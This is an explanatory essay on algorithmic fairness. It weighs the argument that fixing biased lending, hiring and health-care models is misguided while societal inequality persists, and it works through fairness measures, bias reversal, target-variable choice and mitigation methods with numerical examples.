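# Algorithmic fairness and societal bias: whether fixing models is misguided, and how technical and structural remedies can work together

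## The dispute and the terms it uses

Algorithmic fairness work is the research and practice of measuring and reducing unequal treatment or outcomes produced by decision-making models, the programs that help banks choose borrowers, employers choose staff and judges set bail. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers on finding unfair behaviour in software, traces the concern to the late 1960s, when psychometricians began to examine whether educational tests were fair. Machine learning researchers took it up around 2008. It drew wide public attention in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white ones.

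Few people in the field deny that such models often reproduce inequalities that began in society. Some critics conclude from this that correcting the models has little value, or does harm, while those inequalities remain. Others answer that corrections reduce discrimination now, while slower social change continues.

A hypothetical lender trains a model on its past loans to predict who will repay, and it removes race from the data. Its applicants come from two racial groups. Landlords, banks and planners once kept the grandparents of one group out of the neighbourhoods where houses gained value, so its members inherit less today. An applicant with no family money has less savings, and so misses a loan payment when the car breaks down or the employer cuts shifts. The model has no data on race or inheritance, but its data on savings and overdrafts are enough to produce a gap between the groups.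 It approves 80 per cent of applicants from the wealthier group and 40 per cent from the poorer one.

People disagree about what needs fixing. An engineer might start with the model's cut-off, its data or the outcome it predicts. A housing economist would start with the neighbourhoods. The lender's manager may reply that nothing needs fixing because the forecasts are accurate.

The most obvious way to challenge the gap in approvals is to claim disparate impact, the legal idea that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it harms a protected group without sufficient justification. A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts discrimination. But *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks et al., 2026) cites a June 12, 2026 opinion in which the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal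 Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate-impact liability. On that reading, the gap would not in itself be a violation under the Act.

### Bias, injustice and two kinds of remedy

Societal bias means the inequality and prejudice that exist before anyone builds a model and that shape its data and use. The gap in inherited wealth is one example. Another would be a branch manager who, when people still made the loan decisions, rejected creditworthy applicants from certain streets, and whose refusals remain in the loan records.

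Structural injustice is a more specific idea from political philosophy. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Iris Marion Young (2005) argued that it exists when institutions together put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination, or deprive them of the means to develop and use their capacities, while giving others power or abundance. She distinguished it from individual wrongdoing and deliberate state repression. It arises because many people and organisations pursue their own ends within accepted rules.

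Her main example is the clothing trade. The American retailer J.C. Penney contracted with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. The small subcontractors at the bottom of such supply chains are often close to insolvency, and an owner who raised wages would risk losing the order to a cheaper rival. Some of these owners break labour law. Young thought courts should punish them, but she also expected two more factories to open elsewhere for each one that shut.

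The lender's case is similar. Deliberate exclusion may have started the wealth gap, but the gap can continue without anyone intending it, as parents help their children with a deposit, banks price for risk and employers hire people they know. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) starts with the puzzle of why inequality persists even though the law now forbids discrimination in education, employment, lending and housing. Part of its answer is that a chain of causes can produce injustice even when nobody along the chain is to blame.

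A technical remedy is a change to a model's data, target variable, training or outputs that is meant to make its results fairer. The target variable is the measured quantity the model predicts, here repayment. The lender could add rent payments to its data so that people who have never had a mortgage can show they pay on time, or it could set a lower cut-off for the poorer group where the law allows it. A structural remedy changes the institutions, resources, rules or power relations that produce the inequality or govern the decision. Examples include a public grant towards a first deposit and a rule that entitles every refused applicant to a hearing before someone who can reverse the decision.

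The border between technical and structural remedies is blurry. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* borrows the notion of a "structural intervention" from the scholar Ben Green, meaning one that changes what a prediction does to people. A lender that began offering low-scoring applicants a smaller loan and a payment holiday, instead of refusing them, would be making such an intervention without changing the model. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan open the chapter *A broader view of discrimination* in their textbook on fairness and machine learning by saying that many kinds of intervention are possible and necessary, and that only a small fraction are technical fixes.

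### Three families of fairness measure

A fairness measure is a statistic that compares groups, and the main ones can be written with four symbols. Let A be an applicant's group, with a for the wealthier group and b for the poorer. Let Y = 1 if the applicant would repay and Y = 0 if not. Let R be the model's score, its estimate of the chance of repayment, and let Ŷ = 1 if the lender approves. Lenders usually set Ŷ by approving everyone whose R clears a cut-off. The same textbook describes this two-step pattern in its chapter *Classification*.

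Equal selection rates, also known as statistical or demographic parity, require the lender to approve the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equal error rates take account of who would in fact repay. Among good borrowers, the share approved must match across groups, and so must the share approved among people who would default:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 1 and for y = 0

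The full condition has the name equalized odds. A weaker version, equal opportunity, asks for the match only among good borrowers (y = 1).

Calibration concerns the meaning of the score. People with the same score must have the same actual chance of repaying, whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b), for every score r

Course slides from the University of Toronto list the three families as independence, separation and sufficiency, names that are common in technical papers. Sufficiency in the slides is broader than calibration because it applies to the final decision as well as to scores. Notes from Carnegie Mellon University describe calibration as a very weak requirement, though some systems still violate it.

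A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, the model gives only two scores, 0.9 and 0.4, and the lender approves everyone who gets 0.9.

| | Wealthier group | Poorer group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay (the base rate) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |
| Approved | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 720 of 800 (90%) | 360 of 600 (60%) |
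| Approved, among those who would default | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| Would repay, among those scoring 0.9 | 720 of 800 (90%) | 360 of 400 (90%) |
| Would repay, among those scoring 0.4 | 80 of 200 (40%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated, so the manager can truthfully tell a regulator that a score of 0.9 means the same thing for everybody. Yet the lender turns away 40 per cent of the good borrowers in the poorer group and 10 per cent of those in the wealthier one. When base rates differ, as they do here, no useful model can satisfy all three measures, so someone has to choose among them.

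### The sceptical argument

Those figures don't explain why 800 people in one group would repay and only 600 in the other. The standard mathematics takes the population as given. *Classification* states the assumption that nothing the decision-maker does with the data can affect the outcome being predicted, and adds that this often fails in practice. A sceptic starts from the missing explanation and reasons roughly as follows.

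1. Algorithms reflect societal bias.
2. Correcting an algorithm leaves the source of that bias in place.
3. Effort, money and public attention are limited, so what goes into correcting algorithms is lost to reform.
4. Therefore algorithmic fairness work has little value until society changes.

The premises don't fully support the conclusion. Premise 1 could be true of most models while some also add errors, which an engineer can remove without waiting for anyone else. Premise 2 supports "little value" only if relief that leaves the cause untouched is worth little, but such relief might matter to a creditworthy borrower who now gets a loan. Premise 3 requires effort to be transferable, but it is far from clear that time saved on a credit model would go to housing policy. The premise is more plausible for attention, since legislators and newspapers can take up only so many causes.

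Chen and colleagues report a version of this argument and attribute it to "certain researchers", but they cite a 1977 review in *Science* of *America by Design*, a history of technology. That review predates machine-learned lending by decades. Some scholars hold similar views today. According to *Lex Reformatica* (2026), the legal scholar Rashida Richardson maintains that one can begin to address algorithmic bias only by looking to the root cause of injustice. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, now calls such work in hiring "a bandage for a bandage". Davis and Williams (2026), in *The Injustice of Fairness*, would replace fairness with repair and redress.

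### What "misguided" can mean

Critics who call fairness work misguided may be making any of three complaints, and evidence that would establish one can be nearly useless for establishing another.

Critics who call fixing models misguided may mean that it is ineffective, in that people fare no better under a corrected model than under the old one. Davis and Williams write that efforts toward fairness have so far been unsuccessful. To test this, a researcher needs results for real people with and without the correction, such as loans granted or patients admitted to a programme. A narrower gap on a test dataset is weak evidence either way. A few clear successes would refute the claim that corrections never work, but successes might still be rare.

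A milder complaint is that technical work on fairness is insufficient. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) makes this complaint about using statistical methods to address structural injustice. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021), Ben Green argues that formal fairness restricts analysis to isolated decision points, while the harms surround those points. If the lender equalises approvals, the poorer group still has less in savings. Supporting this complaint takes little more than an argument and a look at which inequalities remain, and few defenders of technical work would contest it. It also gives no reason to stop the work, because many insufficient measures are worth having.

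The most serious charge against fixing models is that it causes harm. This is also the hardest charge to prove, because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the fix. The harm could be direct. Tang, London and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* that mitigation focused only on traits such as race can introduce new forms of structural injustice. The harm could also be political. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues that a company that passes a bias audit, which checks a system's results for differences between groups, gains legal protection and faces less outside pressure to change. This is plausible, but a list of incentives does not show that reform slowed anywhere, and even Narayanan grants that the effect is hard to test.

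### The complementary view

Chen and colleagues write that work on algorithmic fairness is "not misguided but complementary" to work on societal fairness. They describe the first as a short-term effort to reduce discrimination within technology and the second as a complex, long-term endeavour, and they want the two to coexist. They add that because people create algorithms, the makers are still responsible for a bias that originates in society. They also credit the field with raising awareness of how automated decisions affect people.

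They also concede that algorithmic fairness fundamentally requires improving societal fairness, including attention to power. They think affected people should help select the problems and steer development throughout, rather than only being consulted at the start. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) similarly argues that addressing the specific bias in COMPAS is desirable, but that addressing the root causes requires systemic change.

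This reply works well against the charge of insufficiency but much less well against premise 3, because two efforts can coexist and still compete for money and attention. The claim that technical work reduces discrimination in the short term needs evidence from outside the literature that Chen and colleagues surveyed. Of their 100 papers, 33 study how to predict credit risk, and one of the public datasets they list for that task holds 1,000 German records from 1994. A method that closes a gap between groups in that dataset has not yet changed who gets a loan. The point about makers' responsibility is stronger, since it does not depend on how large the benefits are.

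Part of the dispute comes from each side's simplified picture of the other. In *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) reviewed 310 articles and identified the assumptions behind them. Technical authors tended to assume that a formula can fully capture a moral or legal ideal, and that a method proven on historical data will keep working. Authors with a social perspective often treated technical methods as a single black box, although some rely on sensitive data and others alter the data. Dolata and colleagues argue that the two sides can be reconciled and call for coordination among technical, legal and social efforts.

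The next section covers premise 1, which depends on how inequality gets into a model and whether the model adds any of its own. Premise 2 is covered in two sections, one on what a correction changes at the moment of decision and one on what happens when decisions repeat over years. The record of corrections in real use then tests the words "little value" in the conclusion. The discussion of the politics of reform covers premise 3 and the charge of harm. The section on what builders and users owe covers whether they would be excused even if every premise held. The section on structural remedies tests the word "until" by examining whether reform has to come first or can go on alongside better models.

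## How social inequality enters a model, and what the model adds

People who disagree about much else often accept the premise that algorithms reflect societal bias. In June 2020 Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, commented on a program that had turned blurred photographs of non-white people, including Barack Obama, into white faces. His explanation was that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, describes the dispute that followed and points out that critics use such statements to attack AI, while developers can use them to argue that the problem lies outside their own work.

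That defence and the sceptical argument both depend on the stronger claim that algorithms only reflect society. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on this dispute, separates where a bias is located from who is responsible for it. It finds that bias can arise when people gather data, design an algorithm or build a model with it.

### Real differences and distorted records

Inequality can enter a model without anybody making a mistake. In the lending example, a model with perfect data would still find the gap between the 80 and 60 per cent repayment rates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) notes that real credit scores similarly carry over disparities in employment and pay, because they predict outcomes related to income.

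Whether an accurate forecast does harm depends on how it is used. A lender favours people who are likely to repay, so a group that injustice has made poorer gets less credit. But when a hospital programme uses an accurate forecast of illness to find the sickest patients, a group that injustice has made sicker gets more help.

Some gaps between groups in a dataset come from how people record outcomes. Suppose the lender's branch staff overlook late payments from customers they know socially but log equally late payments from strangers as defaults. The records will then exaggerate the difference between the groups. Obermeyer and colleagues note that police data measure the crime officers detect, which depends on where they look, and that supervisors' ratings of workers can reflect racial and gender prejudice.

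This kind of error is difficult to catch because developers usually test a model on records they held back from training, and those records contain the same distortion. A model that has learned the supervisors' prejudices will therefore score well on the test. More data won't help if the same supervisors produce it.

### Records of the people someone chose

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, and it also affects employers, colleges and police forces. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) proved that under certain conditions, the more prejudiced a loan manager was against a group, the more a model trained on that manager's files favours the group. They call this bias reversal.

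In a hypothetical example, all applicants have identical savings, income and overdrafts. In each racial group, a third have a 50 per cent chance of repaying, a third have a 70 per cent chance and a third have a 90 per cent chance. The manager can tell them apart in an interview, but nobody records what the manager learned. The manager lends to members of the wealthier group whose chance is at least 60 per cent, but requires at least 80 per cent from the poorer group.

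The loan files now hold two kinds of borrower from the wealthier group, who together repay 80 per cent of the time. They hold only the poorer group's best borrowers, who repay 90 per cent of the time. A model trained on these files, with each applicant's group as an input, will rate a poorer applicant above a wealthier one with the same records, although the true repayment rate for both is 70 per cent.

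The general result takes one line. Let X be the recorded data, and let S = 1 if the manager made the loan. Let U be the amount by which the manager's better-informed estimate exceeds the average for applicants with the same records, and let t be the manager's minimum standard minus that average. Then, for the poorer group b:

P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = b, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = b) + E[U | X = x, A = b, U ≥ t]

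The left side is what the model learns from the files. On the right, the first term is the true repayment rate, and the last is the average unrecorded merit of the people who met the manager's standard. A more prejudiced manager raises t for the poorer group, which raises the last term. In the example, the last term is 20 percentage points for the poorer group and 10 for the wealthier one.

Bias reversal requires several conditions to hold at once. The outcome must be visible only for people the decision-maker selected, and the model must train only on those people. The decision-maker must hold one group to a stricter standard and must know something relevant that is missing from the data. The model must predict the real outcome, measured without bias. It must also be able to tell the groups apart, from a recorded trait or from other data that reveal it. If it can't, the effect can go in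 either direction.

The theorem compares a model trained on a prejudiced manager's files with one trained on a less prejudiced manager's. Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether either model is fair. The favourable treatment may also fail to help borrowers, since the model overstates their chance of repaying and some of the people it approves will default.

Fairly small changes in training can make the model inherit the bias, which is the familiar result. If an engineer trains the model to predict the manager's decision instead of repayment, it learns the stricter standard. It also inherits the bias if the engineer keeps refused applicants in the data and records them all as not having repaid. Rambachan and Roth report that developers of hiring models commonly predict the human decision, and that filling in missing outcomes as zero is common in certain medical applications.

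They checked the theory on records of New York City's stop, question and frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, covering more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. Using only stops that led to a search, they discarded some of the searches to create datasets with different degrees of bias against African Americans. They also withheld the officer's stated reason for the stop from the final models, to stand in for unrecorded knowledge. As the bias in searches grew, a model that predicted contraband from the remaining searches put fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while a model that predicted the search itself put more of them there. Because the researchers created the bias themselves, the exercise confirms the mechanism but doesn't show how often real datasets meet the conditions.

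"Biased data" is too vague a diagnosis. An engineer who knows that the loan files came from a prejudiced manager still can't tell which way the model will be biased without knowing what it predicts and whose records it uses. The direction of the bias also matters for future lending, because a model that chooses the next borrowers can start a feedback loop.

### Too few examples

A prejudiced manager also leaves fewer files on the poorer group. Rambachan and Roth set this problem aside by assuming that the model finds the best possible prediction, which in practice requires a lot of data. With few examples of a group, a model relies heavily on patterns from everyone else. Regular rent payments might be the best sign of reliability among tenants, but a model trained almost entirely on homeowners has little chance to learn this.

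*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) cites facial recognition systems that fail for darker-skinned women and image classifiers that work only in Western settings. High overall accuracy can hide such failures. If a majority group makes up 97 per cent of the data, a model that is correct for 95 per cent of that group and only 60 per cent of everyone else is still about 94 per cent accurate overall.

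Thin data has social causes, because banks and employers have fewer records on people they have excluded. More data can reduce this problem, but not the problem of distorted measurement.

### The choice of target variable

A study of American health care by Obermeyer and colleagues showed how much can depend on the choice of what a model predicts. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

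The researchers obtained one widely used program's scores for patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with their insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. The program did not use race. The sample had 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients, all insured. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

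Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Tests for diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure, cholesterol and anaemia also showed worse health among Black patients.

The reason was that the program predicted the next year's medical costs and used them as a stand-in for need. Its cost forecasts were roughly calibrated. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. A bias audit that checked only whether scores matched costs in each group would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate cost forecast would understate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues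 point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, as well as discrimination and mistrust of the health system, as possible reasons for the lower spending.

To test the effect of changing the target, the researchers trained three models of their own on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their target, and none used race. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

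| Target variable | Black patients in the highest-risk group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all patients' active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The model that predicted illness also identified more of the illness, although it was worse at finding expensive patients. A hospital that mainly wants to save money might still prefer the model that predicts cost, so the choice of target is partly a decision about the programme's purpose.

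The experiment with a new target reached 26.7 per cent. The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a rise in the Black share from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, which comes from a separate simulation, though later accounts often credit it to the changed target. In the simulation, the researchers took the original program's list of patients above the 97th percentile and replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients from below that cutoff until the patients at the margin were equally ill. No hospital could choose patients this way in advance, because the procedure uses their actual health in the year being forecast. The 46.5 per cent figure measures the size of the original disparity.

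Doctors corrected very little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each level of risk would have produced 26.9 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, which covered 3,695,943 patients, and found the same problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, changing nothing else in the system. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

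Both social inequality and the software's design are to blame in this case. Unequal access to care created the gap between illness and spending, which would have existed without the program. But the gap affected who got a nurse because developers across the industry had chosen to predict spending.

### What design adds

Some models exaggerate the patterns in their data, an effect known as bias amplification. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gave early evidence of this in image recognition. Its main dataset had about 60,000 photographs, labelled with the activity and the person doing it. The cook was a man in 33 per cent of the training photographs of cooking, but in only 16 per cent of the model's predictions. Across 212 activities, the share of the more common sex was on average 5 percentage points higher in the predictions than in the training data. The average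 increase was 7.2 points for activities in which one sex made up more than 70 per cent of the training examples, and 3.6 points in a second dataset, which covered everyday objects.

An example helps to explain this. Suppose two-thirds of the cooks in a model's training data are women, and some photographs are too dark to reveal the cook's sex. The model will be right most often if it answers "woman" for all of them, but doing so makes the imbalance in its predictions larger than the two-to-one imbalance in the data.

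The models in that experiment are long out of date, and the measure is limited as a test of fairness. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that it counts only the bias a model adds beyond what is already in its training data. A model that exactly reproduced the original two-to-one imbalance would show no amplification. The survey also describes a later version of the measure that accounts for differences in how often each group appears.

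Subramonian and colleagues separate the effect of design from the effect of data more directly. They compare two uses of the same data. A developer can train a separate model for each group, or one shared model for everybody. Their measure divides one gap by another:

amplification = (gap in error between groups under the shared model) ÷ (gap in error under separate models)

A result above 1 means that sharing a model has widened the gap. In the mathematical analysis, this can happen even when the two groups are the same size. How much the gap widens depends on the number of parameters, the length of training and the strength of a penalty that keeps the model's weights small. Some gaps in error remain however large the model becomes. The analysis covers linear models and a simplified form of neural network, and the tests used artificial or partly artificial data, so the effect could be quite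 different in size in a real credit model. Still, if a developer can change the gap by adjusting a setting without changing the data, the data can't be its only cause.

In *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, machine learning researcher Sara Hooker (2021) disputed the "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. Hooker's examples include training length and differential privacy. Models tend to learn common patterns early and rare ones late, so a developer who stops training early to save money may lose accuracy mainly on small groups. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence a model, which protects privacy but makes it harder to learn from a group with few records.

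Hooker also argued that developers cannot rely on repairing the data. According to *Bias in the Machine?*, to do so they must know in advance which sensitive traits will lead to harm and have complete, reliable labels for those traits. Developers rarely have both. Even when they do, a model may pick up the same information from a proxy, as the lender's model does when it uses savings and overdrafts.

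This argument refutes the claim that models neutrally reflect their data, but it is less useful for determining how much of a given disparity comes from design. In Hooker's examples, the design choice causes harm because the data already contains few examples of a group, often as a result of social exclusion.

### What scale adds

A company that sells screening software can affect applicants at hundreds of employers, while a prejudiced branch manager affects one branch. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied pymetrics, a vendor whose clients asked job applicants to play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and planning. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

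For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. This resembles the training in which Rambachan and Roth found that bias carries over, because the employer had chosen to hire each of those employees. But the company aimed to remove group differences from each model. The models scored every applicant between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score below 0.5 as a rejection. On average, 41.8 per cent of applications scored below 0.5, and a human recruiter was unlikely to consider them further.

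The researchers tested for racial disparities using the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines. The rule flags a job if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the most-selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. When they pooled all the applications, the rule flagged no disparity. The models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants, 56.8 per cent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 per cent of Asian applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants.

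But the guidelines apply to individual jobs, and the results changed when the researchers examined each position separately. Among positions with enough data, 10.6 per cent had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3 per cent on Asian applicants. These positions received 25.9 per cent of all applications from Black applicants and 14.7 per cent of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most-selected group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward.

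The researchers also checked whether the same people were rejected everywhere. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were recommended for none of them. If every position rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants and the decisions were unrelated, the figure would be about 3 per cent. A more careful comparison, using each position's own rejection rate, also found more people shut out than chance would predict. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were rejected from all ten, though only 522 people applied to exactly ten and 84 per cent of applicants applied to just one.

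Employers' use of identical models explains little of this. Employers shared 42 of the models, but very few applicants were scored by the same model at two companies. Most were scored by different models from the same vendor, which reused their stored game results for up to 330 days. Playing the games badly once could therefore hurt a person's applications to several employers.

The researchers also ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But applicants who applied at random within a realistic range of jobs would need 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent. They would need only 10 if the models' decisions were unrelated.

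It is less clear how much of this pattern the shared vendor caused, because a weak candidate may be rejected repeatedly even by employers that have nothing in common. Bommasani and colleagues try to meet this objection with data from an earlier experiment, in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Those applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as would be expected by chance. But the economists had designed them to be equally appealing, which removes most of the differences in quality that would lead employers to agree. The hiring study has no independent measure of applicants' quality, so it can't fully separate the effect of a shared vendor from that of real differences between applicants.

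The racial findings don't depend on that comparison, but they establish only that disparities exist in many positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary for the university's AI institute, describes the tools as increasing racial bias. To show an increase, the paper would need results from people screening the same applicants for the same jobs, and it has none.

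### What a developer can change

Developers have more control over the target variable than over any other route by which inequality enters a model. The manufacturer in the health-care study cut the disparity by changing the target, without new patients, data sources or training methods. A developer at the lender can likewise decide to predict repayment instead of a manager's past approvals. Developers also choose how long to train, how strongly to penalise large weights and whether groups should share a model. Algorithms do reflect societal bias in all these cases, but developers' choices are also part of the cause, because two developers could start with the same society and records and produce different gaps.

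A developer needs help with the other routes. A lender could learn more about the people it usually refuses by approving a small random sample of them, but its managers would have to accept some losses. Better data on small groups requires money and the cooperation of the people in those groups. About 60 per cent of the pymetrics applicants had no race on record, and the researchers had to leave out every position where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. A developer who distrusts supervisors' ratings can look for another measure of performance, but can't make the supervisors fair. How many employers depend on one vendor is up to those employers and perhaps regulators.

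The gap between repayment rates of 80 and 60 per cent originates outside the model. Even with accurate records, a sensible target and careful training, the lender would forecast a lower repayment rate for the poorer group. The lender still has to decide what to do with that forecast. The poorer group's repayment rate will stay near 60 per cent until the applicants' finances or the loan terms change.

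## What correcting a model changes and what it leaves alone

Even a lender with perfect foresight would approve a larger share of one group than of another if the groups repay at different rates. Suppose 1,000 people apply from a wealthier group and 1,000 from a poorer one, and 600 of the wealthier applicants and 400 of the poorer ones would repay. A model that made no errors would approve exactly those applicants, leaving a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups' approval rates.

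One way to close the gap would be for the lender to approve 500 people from each group. It would then refuse 100 people in the wealthier group who would have repaid, and lend to 100 in the poorer group who would default.

| Approved (wealthier, poorer) | Good borrowers refused | Loans that default | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600, 400 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 400, 400 | 200 | 0 | 90% |
| 500, 500 | 100 | 100 | 90% |
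| 600, 600 | 0 | 200 | 90% |

Approving 400 from each group is called levelling down, because it closes the gap by making the better-off group worse off while nobody gains. A developer who looks only at accuracy and the gap in approvals can't distinguish it from approving 600 from each. The section on real use covers how often real corrections level down.

It is also debatable whether the original gap needs correcting. The French financial supervisor ACPR (2026) distinguishes between disparity, bias and discrimination. It holds that a disparity is not necessarily discrimination, because calling it discrimination requires a moral judgement about the context. The perfect model produces a disparity without making any errors. Whether that disparity is unjust depends on why fewer people in the poorer group can repay.

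### Three places to make a correction

Real models make mistakes, and a developer can correct them before, during or after training.

Before training, the developer can change the data. A common method is reweighting. *The more the merrier* (2025), a study of credit scoring, explains that it resamples past records as if group and outcome were unrelated. Each record gets this weight:

weight = (records of this kind expected if group and repayment were unrelated) ÷ (actual records of this kind)

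Suppose the lender's files hold 600 repaid loans and 400 defaults from the wealthier group, and 400 repaid loans and 600 defaults from the poorer group. Half of all the loans were repaid, so the expected number is 500 of each kind in each group. Repaid loans from the poorer group and defaults from the wealthier group each get a weight of 500 ÷ 400 = 1.25. The other records get 500 ÷ 600 = 0.83. In the weighted data, both groups repay half their loans.

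A model trained on the weighted data usually still favours the wealthier group somewhat, because savings still predict repayment and good borrowers in the poorer group have less saved than good borrowers in the wealthier one. A more drastic method, the disparate impact remover, alters savings and every other column until they hold no information about the group. *The more the merrier* warns that this greatly weakens prediction, so the method includes a setting between 0 and 1 for partial repair.

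During training, the developer can change the objective. Training normally searches for the model with the smallest prediction error. The developer can add a penalty:

total loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The number λ (lambda) sets how much error the developer will accept to narrow the gap. In the example, suppose the error is the share of wrong decisions and the gap is the difference in approval rates. The perfect model then has a total loss of 0 + 0.2λ, while approving 500 from each group has a total loss of 0.1 + 0, which is lower once λ is above 0.5. But approving 400 or 600 from each group also has a total loss of 0.1, so the penalty does not prevent levelling down.

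With a fairness constraint, the developer similarly sets a maximum gap between groups, such as 5 percentage points, and looks for the most accurate model that stays within it. In adversarial debiasing, a second model predicts each applicant's group from the first model's outputs, and training adjusts the first model until the second does little better than guessing.

After training, the developer can leave the model unchanged and change how the lender uses its scores. The lender might approve people in the wealthier group who score at least 0.6 and people in the poorer group who score at least 0.5, choosing the cut-offs so that 500 people in each group qualify. It could also choose cut-offs that bring the groups' error rates closer together.

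A lender that buys its model from a vendor may be able to change only the outputs. Setting a different cut-off for each group requires the lender to know each applicant's group, and US credit law forbids lenders to treat applicants differently by race. Reweighting the training data requires group membership only for the people in that data, but many companies lack even that.

The sceptic's second premise is that a correction leaves the source of the bias in place. That is true of all these methods when the source is the gap in wealth, since none of them raises the number of poorer applicants who could repay today above 400. But it is false when the source is in the model, as it was when a health-care company chose to predict spending instead of illness.

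### Why fairness measures conflict

Correcting one disparity often creates another. The perfect model had equal error rates for the two groups, but the rates become unequal when the lender approves 500 people from each. It then accepts all 400 good borrowers in the poorer group but only 500 of the 600 in the wealthier one, or 83 per cent.

Equal error rates can also conflict with equal reliability, meaning that an approval is equally likely to be right in each group. The conflict follows from a formula:

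FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of applicants who would repay. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of good borrowers it refuses. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of approved applicants who repay.

The formula comes from counting loans. Among N applicants, pN would repay, and the lender approves pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every good loan approved, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV bad ones, so multiplying the number of good loans by this ratio gives the number of bad loans. Dividing that by the number of would-be defaulters, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate, and N cancels out.

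Suppose a lender achieves a positive predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, one with a base rate of 0.5 and the other with a base rate of 0.3.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 300 |
| Would repay and approved (70%) | 350 | 210 |
| All approved, of whom 70% repay | 500 | 300 |
| Would default but approved | 150 | 90 |
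| Would default | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 (30%) | 90 of 700 (13%) |

The lender refuses the same share of good borrowers in both groups, and its approvals are equally reliable. Yet a would-be defaulter in one group is more than twice as likely to get a loan as one in the other. This conflict comes from the unequal base rates. If they were equal, the formula would give both groups the same false positive rate. Better engineering can't remove the conflict unless the model becomes perfect. With a PPV of 1, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, but the approval rates still differ.

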